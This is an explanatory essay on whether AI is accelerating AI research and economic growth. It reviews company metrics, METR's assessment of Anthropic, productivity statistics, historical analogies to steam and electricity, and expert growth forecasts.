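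Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure these effects directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so they also propose giving the teams AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, and both.

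## What has been measured of AI's effect on research and output

If AI is restarting the feedback loop between knowledge and invention, it should have effects at every step, from the research tasks that AI systems take over to the economic output that pays for more chips. Measurements up to December 2026 show very large gains on the research tasks and small gains, if any, in economic output.

Most of the figures for the early links come from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on what these companies choose to release.

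### How much research work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures for the code its model Claude writes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index Anthropic later added of how much of the company's research Claude leads. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long its AI agents run and how often people have to step in.

| Company and period | What it measured | Result |
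|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of newly accepted code that Claude wrote | Over 80 percent, up from a few percent before February 2025 |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Lines of accepted code per engineer per day | × 8 compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26 percent, up from under 1 percent in February |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agent workdays per human workday in its research organisation | 3.1 |
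| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | Share of successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person intervened | Over half |

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the increase still implies at least a doubling of each researcher's total output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If 1 percent more code raises research output by a third of a percent, then eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The assumption about quality is questionable, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

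*Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that Anthropic built its index by having Claude agents find about 15,000 pieces of research and development work in its internal messages and documents. Other agents investigated each piece and rated AI's contribution on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

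A share of tasks is also different from a gain in speed. If all tasks took equally long and had to be done one after another, doing 26 percent of them instantly would make research only 35 percent faster. AI also speeds up tasks that people still lead, but the index does not measure by how much.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Judging by OpenAI's figure for interventions, the intern seems to need a lot of help. The figure of 3.1 agent workdays measures how much the agents were used, not what they achieved, since an agent can work for hours on an approach that fails. Each OpenAI researcher also ran more experiments than before, but the company had more computing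 power too. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these figures.

### Carrying out research and directing it

AI systems do best when someone else sets a goal that a computer can check. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic points out that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original program is, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much.

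Anthropic also had agents work on a more open problem, how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers.

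AI's ability to judge what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models to suggest a better step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the work, compared each suggestion with the researcher's actual step. It rated the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 better in 51 percent of cases, and those of its best model of April 2026 better in 64 percent. But in 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The models are getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but the test does not show that they have better judgement overall.

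Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in July 2026. In their study, AI agents did the engineering for research projects, but the original authors rejected the resulting papers.

The work people still do increasingly limits the pace of progress. At Anthropic, engineers produced so much code that reviewing it became a bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote in August.

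### Are AI systems improving faster?

For the loop to grow stronger, more productive research also has to make new systems improve faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index can help to measure this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined effect equals a 12- to 15-fold annual increase in computing power. In their calibration, this is worth about 16 to 18 points a year on the index. A steady gain like this doesn't show that AI is speeding up research, because companies could achieve it by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Evidence of a stronger loop would be a gain larger than the growth in staff and chips can explain.

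Epoch AI tested whether progress has sped up by fitting different curves and checking how well each predicted results not used to fit it. On three of four measures, including the index, progress since 2023 outpaced a single straight-line trend. The best fit for these measures was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Because both lines are straight, the speed-up looks more like the effect of one important invention than of a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger.

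In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The strongest evidence for a larger effect came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

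According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If this means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

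These estimates are not very robust. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that one could still argue from the publicly released models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration.

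Outsiders cannot easily check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other companies go faster.

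Anthropic had earlier reported seeing no sustained twofold acceleration. The same blog post mentions estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from the company's recent system cards (technical reports on new models). METR's central estimate of 1.9 is also slightly below two, and its range includes both earlier figures. The later estimate included additional unreleased models, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 does not show that progress sped up further.

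Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying that AI made them on average about 12 times as productive. If both this figure and METR's are right, most of the gain in individual productivity did not carry over to the finished model. But the self-reports are probably too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it difficult to judge such effects accurately. Employees also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have left undone, such as tidying up old code, and these may contribute little to the next model.

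Even a true twelvefold gain would not show that progress had become self-sustaining. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a gain of that size would be enough for self-sustaining progress only if the newest model scored no more than about 18 points above Anthropic's early-2025 model. Claude Opus 4.8, released before the newest model, already scored 16 points above the early-2025 model.

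### From more code to more output

An increase in coding does not necessarily bring an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. At those figures, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the software, which a count of releases would not measure.

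Many companies now pay for AI. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market article from November 2026, 44.8 percent of the business customers of Ramp, an American provider of company credit cards, paid for Claude and 40.6 percent paid for OpenAI's products. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, so they are not representative of American business. Use seems very uneven, since 1 percent of companies accounted for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data.

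Firms can also pay for AI without benefiting from it. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

The national statistics do not show a clear effect either. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are unreliable, though, and statisticians had just revised the previous quarter's figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives growth of 3.2 percent for 2024 and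 2.3 percent for 2025, so productivity growth did not rise as AI spread.

Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. At the newer rate it doubles in 32 years instead of 47. It is unclear how much of the faster growth comes from AI, because this period began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and output per hour can also rise when firms buy more machinery of any kind.

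These statistics miss some of AI's benefits. Cunningham and colleagues mention a study that estimated chatbots are worth much more to their users than AI companies earn from them. The difference adds to users' welfare, but AI companies can't spend it on chips or research.

AI companies receive large and growing sums for research, but much of the money comes from investors. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, nearly five times that quarter's revenue. This link of the loop therefore still depends partly on investors' expectation that AI will produce much more later.

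### What would show that the loop had closed

The clearest evidence that AI speeds up AI research would be a company whose models improved faster and faster while its staff, chips and research spending stayed the same. These inputs have been growing quickly, so researchers have to estimate how much each contributed. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration covers only one of these inputs. Companies also use computing power to run AI agents, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster progress may therefore come partly from running many more agents rather than from each agent becoming better at research.

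A single increase in speed would also not be enough, because it could be a one-off gain, as the arrival of reasoning models may have been. A one-off gain would be a much less likely explanation if the pace rose from two to three and then five times its old level while inputs stayed constant.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. A rising share would suggest that machines were replacing researchers, but it would not show whether research was going faster.

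For the whole economy, productivity growth would have to keep rising, and AI's earnings would have to pay for more and more of the research. In the third quarter of 2026, labour's share of American business output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which is consistent with machines taking over human work. But this share can also fall when profits rise for other reasons, and if machines were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably be growing faster than 2.1 percent a year.

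## What the industrial revolution implies about the speed of a transformation by AI

In late 2026 American output per hour was still growing by only about 2 percent a year, so nobody could tell from the national statistics how fast AI might transform the economy. Estimates rely largely on comparisons with earlier transformations and on expert judgement.

### The argument from earlier accelerations

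The historical argument is that growth has sped up by a large factor before, so we should not dismiss another large increase just because nobody alive has seen one. World population, for example, grew at least 25 times as fast in the 1950s as it had on average since 10,000 BC. On this view, growth sped up when something that had held back the feedback loop became less important. Coal, for instance, made the British economy less dependent on land. The supply of human researchers now holds the loop back, and AI may remove that limit.

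This conclusion gives neither a probability nor a date, but it counters the claim that growth of 20 percent a year is impossible because no leading economy has ever had it. In 1700, someone could have used the same reasoning to rule out a century and a half of income growth at 2 percent a year, which the United States later achieved.

There have been at most two such accelerations in history, the start of farming and the industrial revolution. The estimated probability of another depends on whether one counts years or doublings of the economy, and that choice rests on a theory of growth rather than on the historical data. Two accelerations in about 10,000 years suggest a roughly 2 percent chance that another will begin in the next century. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, it may make more sense to count doublings. By Roodman's figures, gross world product doubled about nine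 times between 10,000 BCE and 1820. It has grown roughly a hundredfold since then, which is between six and seven doublings, so another acceleration within the next fifty years would not be surprising.

Garfinkel's doubts about the early population figures weaken the case that farming caused a worldwide acceleration. That leaves the industrial revolution as the remaining example, and productivity in England grew slowly for two centuries before growing faster.

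The twentieth century is a counterexample, because American productivity growth fell even though research effort rose 23-fold. Anyone who expects AI to have a different effect has to argue that it would increase research effort much faster than the 4.3 percent a year of that period.

Physical and institutional limits are harder to judge from history. China's economy grew by almost 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978, so a large country can build power stations, ports and factories quickly enough to double its output about every seven years. But China was mostly adopting technology that other countries had already developed.

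### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive as much technological progress in less than ten years as the world made in the past century, unless countries agree to slow it down.

The claim is about technology, but translating it into income gives a sense of the speed. At 2 percent a year, income grows by a factor of 7.2 in a century (1.02¹⁰⁰). To grow that much in ten years, it would have to rise by about 22 percent a year, doubling every three and a half years. That is below the 30 percent a year that Davidson calls explosive.

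The argument depends on how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the work AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as many chips to run them on and each chip does about ten times as much work at a given level of ability. They expect AI systems to match the total research effort of people within two decades. If the AI trend continued after that, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

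They estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold during that decade. The equation for new ideas gives a number of similar size. If λ is 1, the level of technology depends only on the total amount of research, not on how quickly it is done. With research effort growing by 4 percent a year, the next century would contain about 1,260 years of research at today's level. To fit this into ten years, effort would have to grow at a constant rate to about 850 times today's level. If λ is 3/4, to allow for duplicated work, it would have to grow about 2,600-fold. The knowledge exponent φ doesn't affect these figures, because the same discoveries would be just as hard to make over a century.

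MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

So the result can hold even if the growth rates are far off. It depends much more on the assumption that AI research effort can replace human effort and experiments, because if one essential step stays slow, a million more AI researchers may not help. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers could use simulations and old data, and could put enormous effort into designing the few experiments they can run. They also point out that their claim is about average progress, so advances in mathematics, computer science and computational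 biology could make up for a lack of progress in medicine.

This last reply defends the claim by making it less dramatic. Antibiotics, synthetic fertilisers and jet aircraft changed people's lives between 1925 and 2025, but people had to test and manufacture them first. A decade that produced a century's worth of theorems and algorithms might change daily life much less.

### Why steam and electricity took so long

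People also have to put inventions to use before they affect the economy. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam engines and railways together added to the growth of British output per worker. (A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving and ends up with many different uses.)

| Period | Contribution of steam to annual growth, in percentage points |
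|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam had its greatest effect 80 to 100 years after Watt patented his engine in 1769. The estimates leave out gains in other industries that steam made possible, but Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, so including them would make the delay look even longer.

British manufacturers had practical reasons to adopt steam slowly. For most purposes, water power was as cheap or cheaper, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. High-pressure engines used much less coal, but textile mills could not run them economically until the 1840s, when engineers had developed better boilers. Work that took 12.5 pounds of coal in Watt's engines took 5 pounds in mid-nineteenth-century engines and 2 pounds in early twentieth-century ones. Even in 1870, mines and cotton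 mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

Electricity spread faster, but its main effect on American growth still came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The classic study, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990), compares the slow start of electric power with the disappointing productivity growth of the early computer age. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, motors and electric lighting did not reach the halfway mark of adoption until the 1920s.

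David's explanation is that factory owners already had buildings and machines designed for steam or water power, and it did not pay to scrap them while they still worked. At first, many just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing.

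These delays have become shorter. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, but adopted newer technologies sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they started to use new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them.

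In *AI as Normal Technology*, which presents his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, and compares them to the electrification of factories. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limits. Before a hospital can use a diagnostic system that does well on a test, for example, someone has to show that it is safe for patients, train the staff and settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

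### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI that can do a whole office job might come close to installing itself, which earlier technologies could not do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies could bring in such a system much as they hire a remote worker. It would read the firm's documents, use the same email and software as everyone else, and learn the job from colleagues. It could also write programs to connect itself to old computer systems.

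The reasons for the earlier delays give this argument some support. Steam spread slowly mainly because it stayed expensive. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell only about eightfold between 1760 and 1910. By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in less than three years. A firm also doesn't have to tear down its factory to use an AI system that works through existing software.

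But factories gained the most from electric motors by redesigning the work, and firms may have to reorganise in a similar way to get much out of AI. An AI system can draft a new procedure in minutes, but people still have to agree to it, and some of them will lose power or their jobs. Laws may also require a qualified person to sign off on the work. New firms could avoid some of these difficulties by organising around AI from the start, although they need time to win customers.

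The current evidence fits both views. Nine out of ten executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment, as one would expect if adoption is slow. But the AI they were using still needed a lot of supervision, so their experience is weak evidence about systems that could do entire jobs. The essay *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that companies cannot develop such systems in the laboratory alone. If AI has to learn from work in real firms, slow adoption will also delay the development of the systems that are expected to speed adoption up.

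### Arriving sooner and changing direction

Faster progress can matter in two ways. If researchers find a vaccine ten years earlier, many people live who would have died, but medicine in the following century may be much the same. If the first country to develop a new weapon uses it to conquer its neighbours, the world may be different for as long as the conquest lasts. Only the second case is what the philosopher Nick Beckstead called a "trajectory change" in 2013.

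Suppose we plot v(t), how well civilisation is doing in year t. If everything happens *a* years sooner, the curve shifts left and becomes v(t + *a*). A trajectory change gives the curve a different shape, which shifting the old curve cannot reproduce.

To decide whether the industrial revolution was a trajectory change, we need to know what would have happened without it. In Jones's simulation, the take-off would still have come, about 300 years later, if inventors' rewards had stayed at their nineteenth-century level. The revolution would clearly be a trajectory change compared with a world where people stayed farmers forever, but the simulation suggests it is more useful to compare it with a world that industrialised later.

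| Effect | How lasting it has been | Would later industrialisation have had the same effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller families | Births have fallen in almost every country that became rich, and have mostly stayed low | Probably |
| Balance of power between regions | China and India made over half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and under a tenth in 1900, but China alone now makes about 30 percent | Perhaps not, since another region might have led |
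| Carbon dioxide in the air | Up from about 280 to over 420 parts per million, and 15 to 40 percent of emissions will stay in the air for more than a thousand years | Probably, unless people had found cleaner energy first |
| Nuclear weapons | States can dismantle them, but people would still know how to build them | Probably, though different states might have had them first |

The answers in the last column are judgements, since we can't rerun history to check them. The balance of power is the best candidate for a trajectory change, because it depended on who industrialised first. China has regained much of its share of manufacturing, but European empires left borders, languages and legal systems that still exist. Most of the other effects probably follow from industrialisation wherever and whenever it happens.

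If this is right, who controls AI first and in what order new technologies arrive may matter more in the long run than how fast AI speeds up growth.

### How long societies have to adjust

Acceleration can still change the direction of history if some things speed up and others do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every historical process ran ten times as fast, including people's thoughts, the same events would simply happen sooner. But people cannot think ten times as fast, so for them a tenfold acceleration of technology would be like living through the last century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

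They illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions, believed the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within a day.

Britain's response to industrialization shows how long ordinary institutions can take to adapt. Arkwright opened his first cotton mill in 1771. Parliament limited working hours in cotton mills for apprentices in 1802 and for other children in 1819, but hardly anyone enforced either law. It appointed paid inspectors in 1833. It did not set up a national system of elementary schools until 1870, or introduce national insurance against sickness and unemployment until 1911.

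Parliament thus needed 62 years and several attempts to get a factory law that worked. Some children would have been spared decades of dangerous work if it had acted as fast as the technology changed, but it learned mainly by seeing what went wrong. If technology had moved ten times as fast, the mills would have gone through the same changes in a little over six years, less than the maximum term of a Parliament at the time. Legislators would hardly have had time to find out that the first law had failed.

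AI could also help governments learn faster, for example by predicting the effects of a law or finding out sooner that people are not obeying it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that such advice might help significantly, but that officials may not trust it in time or may listen only when it suits them. Slow adoption by ordinary firms would give institutions longer to adjust to changes in employment. It would slow new weapons less, because a few governments can develop and use them without waiting for everyone else.

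### What economists and forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of expected growth under AI is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public.

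They asked for the average annual growth of American GDP, adjusted for inflation, over the five years up to 2030 and the five years up to 2050. Participants first gave forecasts based on everything they believed. They then gave forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, matches the cost and reliability of a person today, and can finish years of research in months or even days. The instructions said that this described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

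| Group | Median forecast for 2045–2049 | Median if AI progress is rapid | Typical range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The ranges run from the median participant's 10th percentile to the median participant's 90th. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 percent, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

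All these medians are far below the 22 percent annual growth of a compressed century. Even if AI could outperform people at most work by 2030, the typical economist would expect the American economy of 2050 to be only about 25 percent larger than otherwise. Some AI experts forecast growth above 10 percent. But Karger and colleagues cut off individual forecasts at 10 percent when combining them, so the combined results do not show how seriously the forecasters took growth of 20 or 30 percent.

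Other estimates that Karger and colleagues review differ much more widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how good AI will become. Their forecasts may therefore not converge as AI improves until its economic effects are visible.

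Small changes in wording can also change such forecasts a lot. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap of almost 70 years suggests many respondents had no settled view.

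The survey by Karger and colleagues avoids some of this vagueness, because GDP growth has an official definition and participants spent about eight hours on their answers. But only 121 of the 4,866 experts they invited ended up in the final sample, and those who agreed to take part may have had unusual views. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions whose answers were known within about a year, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts 25 years ahead.

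The economists' written explanations also show that their forecasts are partly based on the same historical evidence. They most often explained their expectation of modest growth by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. If AI turns out to do much of the work of adoption itself, the comparison with electricity will have been misleading and their forecasts will be too low.
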